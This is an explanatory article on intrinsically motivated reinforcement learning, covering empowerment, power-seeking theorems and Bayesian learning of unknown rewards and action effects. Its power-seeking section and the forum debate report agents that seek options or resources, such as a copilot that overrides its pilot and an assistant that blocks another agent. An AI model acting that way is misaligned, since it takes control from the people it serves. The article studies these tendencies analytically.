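# Learning distributions over objectives and rewards in intrinsically motivated agents

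## Agents, rewards and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to get more reward. Usually a designer sets that reward, such as points for winning a game or finishing a job. An intrinsically motivated agent acts on a signal that it computes itself, such as how unfamiliar its observations are or how much its actions can influence. For example, an owner might bring a robot with wheels, a camera and a gripper into a workshop. Within its reach are a bench, a box of mixed bolts, a tray and a drawer that opens at the press of a button. The owner has a job in mind but has not yet told the robot what it is, so the robot must choose what to do in the meantime.

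The robot could stand still, try everything once, practise movements that most jobs would need, or guess at the job and watch whether the owner pays. In one family of approaches, the robot treats both the job and the workings of the workshop as unknown. It keeps probabilities over both, revises them after each trial (one attempt whose outcome it can learn from) and picks actions by expected value. Whether this works better than the simpler approaches is disputed, and following the dispute requires some definitions.

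### The workshop as a decision process

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* describes everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, what its gripper holds, whether the drawer is open and where each bolt lies. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward or pressing the button. The *action effects*, also called transition probabilities, give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. For example, pressing the button might open the drawer with probability 0.9 and jam it with probability 0.1. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as 1 when the owner accepts a finished tray and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if the drawer jams more often as it wears, the state has to include the wear.

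A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, given what the robot has observed. Its quality depends on the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, to the return, so the robot would choose it over a reward of 0.3 now but not over 0.4 now. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the same reward adds about 0.001, which is small enough to ignore. Since the effects of actions involve chance, one policy can lead to many different returns. We therefore compare policies by their expected return, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. *A survey on intrinsic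 motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the same definitions formally.

All of this assumes a reward function. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the conventional theory "takes the existence of a reward signal as a given" and leaves aside the processes that generate it. Barto counts this as an advantage, because the same algorithms then work with any signal. But without a reward function, the workshop robot still has states, actions and action effects, but no policy has a return, so there is no basis for ranking sorting bolts above spinning on the spot.

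### Task rewards, bonuses and intrinsic objectives

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when it aims at an outside reward, such as a prize or a wage, and intrinsically motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake. Barto recounts a 1950 experiment in which rhesus monkeys learned, over many hours, to unlatch a mechanical puzzle even though they got no food or water for it. In machine learning, "intrinsic" covers two easily confused uses of a signal.

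The *task reward* is the number that someone outside the agent assigns to a task's outcome, here the owner's payment for a tray. Barto explains that the component delivering the reward signal can still be inside the robot's casing, because the theory's "agent" is only the part of the robot that learns from reward. Aubret and colleagues add that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. Novelty, by contrast, decreases as the agent becomes familiar with something.

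An *added intrinsic reward* is a bonus on top of the task reward that is meant to help the agent learn the task. Designers use one when task rewards are rare. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. Either takes a long run of correct moves, which an agent that explores naively almost never completes. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar rooms gives the agent something to learn from before it scores. The game score still counts toward the total reward, and the designer can use it to check whether the bonus helps.

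An *intrinsic objective pursued alone* has no task term. A robot that maximises its influence over the workshop might stay within reach of the drawer all day, and its signal would be just as high if the owner wanted the bolts sorted. People can confuse such an objective with a bonus added to a task reward because the two may have the same formula. If a novelty bonus speeds up the learning of a game, this shows that novelty is useful alongside the score. It doesn't show how the agent would play on novelty alone, which is what matters for a robot with no assigned task.

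Three intrinsic quantities account for most of the debate:

- Novelty-seeking rewards observations that the agent has rarely met or has predicted badly so far.
- Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works, as its own probabilities measure it.
- Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations or states.

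*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) distinguishes empowerment from novelty and information gain because empowerment favours states where the agent has the most control, regardless of how often the agent has visited them or how certain it is about them. After a thousand presses, the drawer is no longer novel and the robot has almost nothing left to learn from it, but the drawer adds as much to the robot's empowerment as it did on the first day. Novelty and information gain are less distinct from each other. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a 2016 result that a bonus for rarely seen observations amounts to information gain, provided that the agent keeps a probability model of what it observes.

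### Beliefs about the job and about the workshop

Suppose the robot has narrowed its job down to either sorting the owner's bolts by size or clearing the bench. Each candidate is a reward function, and a *distribution over reward functions* assigns each candidate a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The robot starts with a probability of one half on each, which is its *prior*. It then sorts a tray of bolts, and the owner pays. If the job is sorting, the owner pays for such a tray with probability 0.8, because some trays will not be good enough. If the job is clearing the bench, the owner pays with probability 0.3, because sorting sometimes removes enough clutter.

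Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the robot's probabilities after the evidence. The robot multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the observed payment under that candidate, then divides by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

$$P(\text{sort} \mid \text{paid}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

The probability for clearing the bench drops to about 0.27, and the robot's estimate that another sorted tray would earn a payment rises from 0.55 to 0.66. A second payment would raise the probability for sorting to 0.88. Had the owner refused the first tray, the probability for sorting would have fallen to 0.22. This is a slightly bigger change than the payment caused, because the probabilities under the two candidates differ by a larger ratio for refusals (0.2 against 0.7, a ratio of 3.5) than for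 payments (a ratio of 2.7). The evidence affects the robot's belief only through this ratio, so if a sorted tray earned a payment with probability 0.8 under either candidate, the payment would leave the robot at one half.

A *distribution over action effects* follows the same rule, except that the unknown is itself a probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot initially treats every probability that the button opens the drawer as equally likely. After $m$ presses that opened the drawer and $n$ that did not, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next press works at $(m+1)/(m+n+2)$. Three successes in four presses give 4/6, or about 0.67. The robot only needs to store the two counts, not the order of the presses. Its beliefs about the probability form a beta distribution. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki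 and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension to any number of outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution, which suits an action that could leave the drawer open, shut or jammed. The review treats unknown reward separately, as one of six complex variants of the reinforcement learning problem.

It is useful to keep the two kinds of belief separate because they change in response to different evidence. Every press of the button improves the robot's estimate for the drawer, whether or not it receives a reward. Its belief about the job changes only when it observes something that is more likely under one candidate job than the other. A robot alone in the workshop overnight can therefore learn a great deal about the drawers without learning anything about what its owner wants.

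### Where the ideas came from

The Bayesian side of the subject is the older one. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) noted that a decision-maker may not know the full set of permitted decisions, their effects, the duration of the process, or even "the over-all purpose of the process". They proposed starting from a prior estimate of what each decision leads to, acting as though it were true, and revising it as results came in. They paired the physical state with an "information pattern", which records the decision-maker's current beliefs, and looked for the best decision for each such pair. In their worked example, a random push of 0 or 1 disturbs the system with unknown probability, and two counts summarise the whole past, as with the drawer. The goal in that example is known. Bellman and Kalaba left unknown goals for later, placing "the criterion function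 itself" last in their closing list of uncertainties still to examine.

Agents unsure of their own reward appear in this literature almost from the start. *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (Kalaba, 1959) includes a case in which the controller knows its objective only in part, and *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) uses Bayesian methods to treat both kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (Martin, 1967) is a book on the approach, based on a 1965 doctoral thesis. *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter* (Kurano, 1972) cites Martin for the Bayesian analysis.

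Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* credits Bellman and Kalaba's *On adaptive control processes* (1959), published nearly forty years earlier, with settling in principle when an agent should try something new and when it should stay with what works. The solution is hard to compute in practice because the number of state-and-belief pairs grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002) developed approximate methods for the problem and used its current name, the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), which is a decision process whose state also includes what the agent has learned.

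Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described an agent that generates its own reward signal from curiosity, defined as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. An earlier design of Schmidhuber's rewarded the controller for prediction errors. In a noisy environment, such a controller keeps returning to whatever no model can predict, and collects reward without improving its model. The 1991 design instead rewards improvement in the reliability of the predictions. In a test environment of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly lawful, the model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test set no other task, so this result concerns only the quality of the model. Schmidhuber's formula adds the curiosity signal to the external reward, "if there is any", so curiosity can be either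 a bonus or the only objective.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a single utility function that could serve any organism. They argued that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person each widen what the individual can do next. Their measure, empowerment, quantifies this and is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. They hypothesised that such a universal function exists and helps individuals survive. The choice between intrinsic reward signals is still open. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares them by the evidence that an agent gathers when it maximises each one.

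### Four views on the robot without a job

One view is that a single task-free objective, with empowerment as a leading candidate, is enough for the robot to behave sensibly in any workshop. A rival view is that the robot should treat both its job and the effects of its actions as unknown and plan with its probabilities over both, so that it experiments when it expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by experimenting. Others think the designer should work out which jobs the robot is likely to meet and shape its reward or training for them before it arrives. Another view is that the robot should learn its own preferences from experience, in which case there may be no hidden job to discover.

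## The view that one task-free objective is enough

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, point out that nobody forms this preference by imagining their whole life with and without the corkscrew. They suggest that people rely on a general liking for being prepared, and that a machine could do the same. The workshop robot would then keep its gripper free, stay near the bench and avoid getting stuck in a corner, because each of these lets it do more of the jobs its owner might name.

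Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, complain that designers usually write a utility function for one system and one task, and have to redo the work when either changes. Living things partly avoid this through homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature within bounds, but those variables had to evolve separately for each group of organisms. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that doesn't require choosing such variables. They found a hint in board games such as Othello, where players try to keep many legal moves available if nothing else decides between two moves. They suggest something similar for an agent without a goal: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

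Salge and colleagues want empowerment to be local, universal and task-independent. An agent should be able to compute it from what it knows about its surroundings, the same formula should fit any body in any world, and no goal should appear in the formula. But they note that a robot that maximises empowerment will not enter a state that leaves it few options, even if its owner wants it there. They therefore hypothesise only that empowerment helps artificial agents with a range of goals, rather than every goal.

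### Counting the futures an agent can choose

Suppose that an agent in state $s$ is about to carry out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, and will then observe the resulting state $S_{t+n}$. Its empowerment in $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that the later state reveals about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Here the channel is the world, its input is the action sequence, and its output is the later state. The original definition uses later sensor readings instead of states, which is equivalent if the agent can observe the whole state.

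If every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose the robot is at the bench and has three moves, in which it can open the drawer or leave it shut, drop a bolt in the tray or leave it in the box, and slide the tray left or leave it where it is. This makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible arrangements, so the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If it is stuck in a corner where it can only stay put or shift forward by its own length, it can reach two states and has 1 bit. Adding action sequences doesn't increase empowerment unless they lead to new states, so a hundred ways of spinning a wheel that all leave the robot in the same place count as one outcome.

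Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on an endless grid where the agent can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay still. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. When the box could not move, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now control the box's position as well as its own. The formula was the same in both cases, and nobody had told the agent that boxes matter. But when the agent could push the box without sensing it, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere. Empowerment includes only control that the agent can perceive, so the choice of sensors affects which places look attractive.

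### Finding the maximum when actions are unreliable

Counting outcomes can overstate control when one action can have several outcomes. The drawer's button, for example, jams the drawer one time in ten. Suppose a jammed drawer looks the same as a shut one, and the robot can either press the button or wait. If it later sees an open drawer, it must have pressed the button. If it sees a shut drawer, it probably waited, but it might have pressed the button and jammed the drawer. Its control over the drawer is therefore less than 1 bit.

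The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972, finds the exact value by repeated adjustment. It starts with equal probabilities on all actions. For each action $a$ it then computes a score $d(a)$, which measures how far the outcomes of that action stand out from the mixture of outcomes that the current probabilities produce:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\, p(s' \mid b)}$$

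It multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability from actions whose outcomes resemble those of other actions to actions with distinctive outcomes.

If the robot were equally likely to press or wait, it would see an open drawer 45% of the time. Waiting scores 0.86 and pressing scores 0.65, so the first estimate of empowerment is their average, 0.758 bits. The update lowers the probability of pressing from 0.5 to 0.464 and raises the estimate to 0.763, which further updates leave unchanged to three decimal places. If the robot could tell a jammed drawer from a shut one, its empowerment would be one bit, because any change in the drawer would show that it had pressed.

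The method suits small worlds because it has to consider every sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. In larger worlds, researchers settle for a lower bound on empowerment that a neural network can learn. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes one that uses a network trained to guess which action led from one state to the next. The agent's reward is the log-probability the network assigns to the actual action, minus the log-probability the agent's policy assigned to it. The reward is high when the agent's actions are varied but can still be inferred from their results. The average reward never exceeds the true empowerment.

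Belikov adds that empowerment is a property of the state, the available actions and their effects. Strictly, then, an agent cannot raise a state's empowerment by practising there. It can only move to a state with higher empowerment or change the world around it. Empowerment also gives the agent little reason to explore, because it does not measure how much the agent still has to learn, and Salge and colleagues regard it as a complement to curiosity. A robot at a well-equipped bench would have no direct reason to find out what is in the next room. This weakens the claim that one objective is enough, unless curiosity follows from empowerment in the long run.

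### Why options should help with most goals

The corkscrew example makes it plausible that options are useful whatever the goal. Philosophers of AI use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying intact or gathering resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

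They take an environment without a reward function and consider all the reward functions that it could have. The POWER of a state (in capitals, to separate it from the everyday word) is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can get from $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average per step.

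Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can get only that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average. With eight states to choose from, the average is 8/9. Going from two options to eight triples empowerment, from 1 bit to 3, but raises the expected reward by only a third. On these assumptions, each extra option raises the expected reward by less than the one before, and bits of empowerment do not convert into reward at a fixed rate.

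These figures depend on the assumed distribution. If every reward function in it rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about *most* reward functions, which they define by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose that turning left leads to one final state, turning right leads to a choice of two, and the three final states have rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Turning right is better in four of the six possible assignments, because only two put the 5 on the left. In general, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function as the second.

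That result holds at every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. A second theorem covers more environments but applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run possibilities. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although few of those reward functions resemble the real score.

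The theorems assume that the world is finite and fully observable and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable and that training need not produce a near-optimal agent. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they extend the argument to many other ways of making decisions, and in one example raise the guaranteed share of shuffled reward functions from a half to three-quarters. The theorems are also limited by their definition of "most", which gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, although designers are not equally likely to choose each one. For example, an owner is much more likely to want sorted bolts than a particular pattern of bolts on the floor.

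The theorems also do not directly apply to a task-free objective, because they describe agents that have a reward function and know what it is. Such an agent keeps its options open so that it can later use one of them to get reward. An agent that maximises empowerment has no reward to pursue, so it looks for the state with the most options and stays there. Turner and colleagues prove that, if there are several states where an agent could remain forever, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal not to settle there. They illustrate this with a robot that idles in the centre of a room, which is roughly where empowerment would send it. The theorems therefore support passing through well-connected states much more than staying in them.

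Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives sensible answers in some cases where empowerment does not. But computing POWER requires choosing a distribution over reward functions, a choice that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Cannell's long-run argument and its critics

In the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that the further ahead agents with different goals plan, the more similar their best plans become, because they all first need knowledge, wealth, health and influence. As the discount factor approaches 1, maximising power would then lead to the same plans as maximising the agent's true utility, for a wide class of utility functions. On this view, curiosity does not need to be a separate objective, because an agent has to understand the world before it can control it.

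Cannell is mainly interested in AI systems that serve people. Such a system could maximise the empowerment of the people it serves and let them decide what to do with it, so it would not need a detailed model of human values, which are complicated and change over time. Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a grid world had no information about the goal of another agent, the leader. By maximising the leader's choices, the assistant learned to open a door for the leader and to get out of the way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with the reward at its end, because a tunnel offers few options.

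The long-run claim is stronger than what the theorems prove. Turner and colleagues show which of two branches most reward functions favour, but not that whole plans become identical. Plans that begin the same way can still serve different goals.

Several commenters on the post pressed this point. One argued that people want fun, and want not to suffer, as ends in themselves. People and animals play long before they could know that play will make them more capable. Evolution may have favoured playfulness because it led to more control, but that doesn't mean control is what people want. If they value fun for itself, a system that maximises their empowerment will provide fun only when it increases empowerment. Cannell replied that the hypothesis is that organisms act *as if* they were maximising empowerment, and that much of fun is related to empowerment anyway. This explains how fun and empowerment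 came to be linked, but it doesn't show that people would be content with control if they had no fun.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compared the process to rivers that all run to the same ocean. People with very different values would all end up wanting power and forget the values they started with. Steiner added that such a system would oppose anything a person wanted to do with their power, because using power depletes it. A third commenter gave a small real example from *Assistance via Empowerment*, in which a software copilot helped people land a spacecraft in a video game. When the copilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because the craft had more options in the air than on the ground.

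Cannell answered that the game is too short for the long-run argument to apply. A craft with limited fuel and years of missions ahead would keep more options by landing safely. This is reasonable for that example, but it makes the agent's behavior depend on the horizon. The same commenter noted that a short horizon produces hovering and a long one produces hoarding, where the system never lets anyone spend their savings. No task-free principle determines how long the horizon should be between these extremes.

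Cannell eventually conceded that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and gave this as the reason for "almost" in the title. For example, someone who buys an expensive meal to eat at home alone is trading long-term options for present enjoyment, and a system that maximised only that person's empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell proposed learning people's short-term values separately, so the proposal now combines a general objective with a learned one. Cannell also accepted that the convergence fails for some goals, such as an agent's wish to stop existing.

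### Empowerment in a larger world

For years, supporters of empowerment could cite only small demonstrations. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to test the predicted behaviour in worlds too large for calculating empowerment exactly. They measure control with *skills* instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a labelled policy that can react to what happens along the way. A state is empowering if the agent can carry out many skills from there that lead to recognisably different futures.

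Their method trains two policies together. The first carries out skills. A classifier predicts which skill was used from the state where it began and a later state, and the policy earns reward when the prediction is correct. If there were eight equally likely skills and the classifier always identified the right one, the later states would carry 3 bits about the skill, the same as the eight arrangements at the bench. If the classifier could do no better than chance, they would carry none. The average score is a lower bound on empowerment, because a better classifier or set of skills could only reveal more control.

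The second policy uses this estimate as its reward and learns to go to states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, the second policy moves first, and then the agent carries out a randomly chosen skill from the state it has reached. This order lets the agent practise in the states the second policy visits, and the estimate is only reliable where the agent has practised. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the agent no longer reached the good positions consistently.

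They tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The game has 17 actions and 22 achievements. After a billion steps of training without any score, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per run. The best earlier result for intrinsically motivated exploration with the same amount of training was about 5.5. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it learned to build a shelter out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, and it dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

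This is good evidence that empowerment can produce resource-gathering, tool use and survival without separate rewards for them, but weaker evidence that empowerment is enough. The agent still missed about two-thirds of the achievements, and the examples of shelter-building and tool use each come from a single training run.

Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in Crafter only over the agent's inventory, meaning the items it carries, though the agent could still see everything else. They explain that they did not want it to seek control over its health, hunger or thirst, because precise control of health would include a skill for lowering it. The general formula treats the ability to starve at will as an option like any other. People don't see it that way, so the researchers had to build that preference into the objective themselves.

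Their other experiments show how much this choice can matter. They put a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables that describe the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the position of the ball, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. The body, the arena and the formula were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the designer's choice of variables.

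A supporter could fairly reply that empowerment has always been relative to what an agent perceives, as the invisible box showed, and that a list of variables specifies much less than a reward function does. The inventory restriction doesn't rank a pickaxe above a sapling, and nobody described a shelter to the agent. But the list still brings in knowledge about which changes matter, and in Crafter that knowledge closely matches what the test measures. Many achievements consist of obtaining or making an item, so some of the improvement over 5.5 may come from the choice of the inventory and not from empowerment. For the workshop robot, the designer would have to decide whether the positions of bolts, the state of the drawer or the scratches on the bench should count, which would be hard without some idea of the jobs the owner might want done.

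### Keeping options open while pursuing a goal

Empowerment can also play a smaller part, as a way of staying flexible when there is a goal but it might change. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the channel-capacity formula but count only behaviour that also serves a given task:

$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;\, S_{t+h} \mid S_t = s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A^h)\right] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

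$Q(s, a^h)$ is the expected return from executing the sequence $a^h$ and then behaving optimally, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the lowest average return the agent will accept. The result measures how many options the agent has left after ruling out behaviour that serves the goal too badly. The computation adds a term $\mu Q$ to each sequence's score in the Blahut-Arimoto update. The goal has no influence at $\mu = 0$, where the agent only maximises empowerment, but once $\mu$ is large enough the agent follows the optimal policy for the task.

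At intermediate values of $\mu$, the agent can look cautious. In one grid world, the shortest way to the goal leads through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options. At $\mu = 0.03$ it stops at the entrance, at 0.04 it stops one cell inside, and at 0.17 it goes all the way through. The agent that stops at the entrance never finishes its task. Whether stopping there is a mistake depends on how likely the task is to change.

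Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested this in a larger grid world by moving the goal to a random place 5 to 8 steps after the start. A cautious agent with $\mu = 0.03$ took a longer, open route around the tunnel, while an optimal agent headed straight for the first goal. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse than the optimal one and perhaps slightly better. However, the comparison favors the cautious agent because it counts reward only from when the goal moved, which leaves out the disadvantage of its longer route before then.

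Another of their experiments has two goals. Agents with two different settings of $\mu$ both travel up the middle of the grid, where they can still reach either goal, and turn off only when they have to choose. The agent with the higher $\mu$ then crosses a stretch where its moves often slip, while the agent with the lower $\mu$ takes a small penalty to reach the other goal, where its moves are reliable. Similarly, if the workshop robot knew that its job was either sorting bolts or clearing the bench, it could begin by gathering the loose bolts into the tray, which is useful for both.

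Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that a larger $\mu$ makes an agent act as if it were more confident that the given goal is the real one, so $\mu$ stands in for a probability. But the designer sets $\mu$ by hand, so the robot's apparent confidence stays the same even if the owner pays for one tray of sorted bolts and refuses the next.

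## The view that goals and action effects are both unknowns to be learned

A robot that uses Catenacci Volpi and Polani's method has a fixed degree of confidence in its goal. On the Bayesian view, the robot should work out that confidence itself. This view treats the owner's wishes as another fact about the workshop that the robot does not know yet, like how often the drawer's button works.

### One prior for rewards and action effects

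The agent in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) starts with a prior over all possible MDPs, given fixed lists of possible states, actions and rewards. Each MDP fully describes one possible workshop, including how reliable the button is and what the owner pays for. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) compares this to a device that Harsanyi introduced to game theory in 1967. Chance draws one MDP before the agent's first move and hides the result. The agent's ignorance about how its world works then becomes ignorance about a hidden part of the state.

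There are infinitely many MDPs, so the agent cannot store a probability for each. For action effects, it can store counts instead. Suppose that an action in some state has $k$ possible outcomes with unknown probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$. A Dirichlet distribution describes the agent's beliefs about these probabilities using one positive number $\phi_i$ for each outcome:

$$f(p \mid \phi) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{\phi_i - 1}$$

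If the agent then sees outcome $i$ happen $n_i$ times, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$. The exponents add, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with counts $\phi_i + n_i$. The probability that outcome $i$ happens next is its updated count divided by the sum of all the updated counts.

A uniform prior sets every count to 1. If the button opens the drawer in eight of the first ten presses, the counts become 9 and 3, and the probability that the next press works is 9/12, or 0.75. If the robot treats "shut" and "jammed" as separate outcomes, the uniform prior has three counts, and the same eight successes give 9/13, or 0.69. An owner who trusts the button could start the robot with counts of 9 and 1, which would give 17/20, or 0.85. These differences fade with experience, and after 800 successes in 1,000 presses, all three priors give 0.80.

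The robot can learn about rewards in a similar way. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple method for all-or-nothing rewards, which keeps a pair of counts for each action in each state. But with separate counts, the robot learns nothing about a tray of large bolts from a reward for sorting a tray of small ones. A short list of candidate jobs lets it apply what it learns from one tray to others. When a reward raised the probability that the job was sorting from 0.5 to 0.73, it changed the reward the robot expected from sorting any tray and from clearing the bench. The list therefore speeds up learning if it includes the real job.

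Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that most research on this approach assumes a known reward function, because designers usually choose the reward themselves but find action effects hard to model in advance. The mathematics extends readily to unknown rewards, but researchers have less experience with them.

### When evidence about one unknown bears on the other

After each action, the robot sees the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. In any given MDP, the probability of this pair is the probability of $s'$ multiplied by the probability of $r$ given $s'$. If the robot's prior treats the reward function and the effects of actions as independent, its posterior will too, so it can update the two beliefs separately. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe this independence as a common assumption.

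If the robot cannot see what its action did, its beliefs about the goal and about the action's effect become dependent on each other. Suppose the robot pushes a tray of sorted bolts down a chute to its owner in the next room. The chute is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and the job is equally likely to be sorting bolts or clearing the bench. The owner pays only if the job is sorting and the tray arrives. If no payment comes, the robot can rule out one of the four combinations, a sorting job with a clear chute. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability that the job is sorting and the probability that the chute is clear both fall to 1/3. If the robot then finds the chute clear, the job cannot be sorting. If it finds a blockage, the probability of sorting returns to 1/2, because the blockage explains the missing payment.

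The prior can also link goals and action effects. For example, an owner who needs sorted bolts may take better care of the drawer. If the button works with probability 0.9 when the job is sorting and 0.5 when it is clearing the bench, one successful press raises the probability of sorting from 0.5 to 0.64. A robot alone in the workshop overnight could then learn something about its job by pressing the button.

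### Putting beliefs into the state

To plan well, the robot has to take into account that its probabilities will change as it learns. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) handles this by making what the robot has learned part of the state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define it as follows:

- A state is a pair $\langle s, h \rangle$. Here $s$ is the physical state, and $h$ is the history of all the states, actions and rewards so far.
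- The actions and the discount factor are the same as in the underlying MDPs.
- The reward $\bar{R}(s,h,a)$ for an action is its average reward over the possible MDPs, weighted by their posterior probabilities given $h$.
- The probability of each next state and reward is a posterior average too. The new history $h'$ is the old one with the latest action, reward and state added.

The highest expected return from any such state then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

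$$V^*(s,h) = \max_a \left[ \bar{R}(s,h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,r} P(s', r \mid s, h, a)\; V^*(s', h') \right]$$

A policy that achieves this value is Bayes-optimal. Since $h'$ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action depends on what the agent can do once it knows the result.

If the rewards are known, counts can replace the history. Suppose the drawer is shut and the counts are 9 for opening and 3 for staying shut. Pressing the button opens the drawer with probability 0.75, which makes the counts 10 and 3, or leaves it shut with probability 0.25, which makes them 9 and 4. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, explain when this replacement works. Among other conditions, the summary of the past must determine the chances of the next state, and the agent must be able to update it one step at a time.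 The physical state alone doesn't meet these conditions when action effects are unknown, because a shut drawer looks the same whether its button usually works or usually fails.

*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that an agent can solve a BAMDP exactly over a limited number of steps. Full planning is usually intractable, however, so agents in *EUBRL* (2025) and other work have to approximate it.

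### Why exploration needs no separate drive

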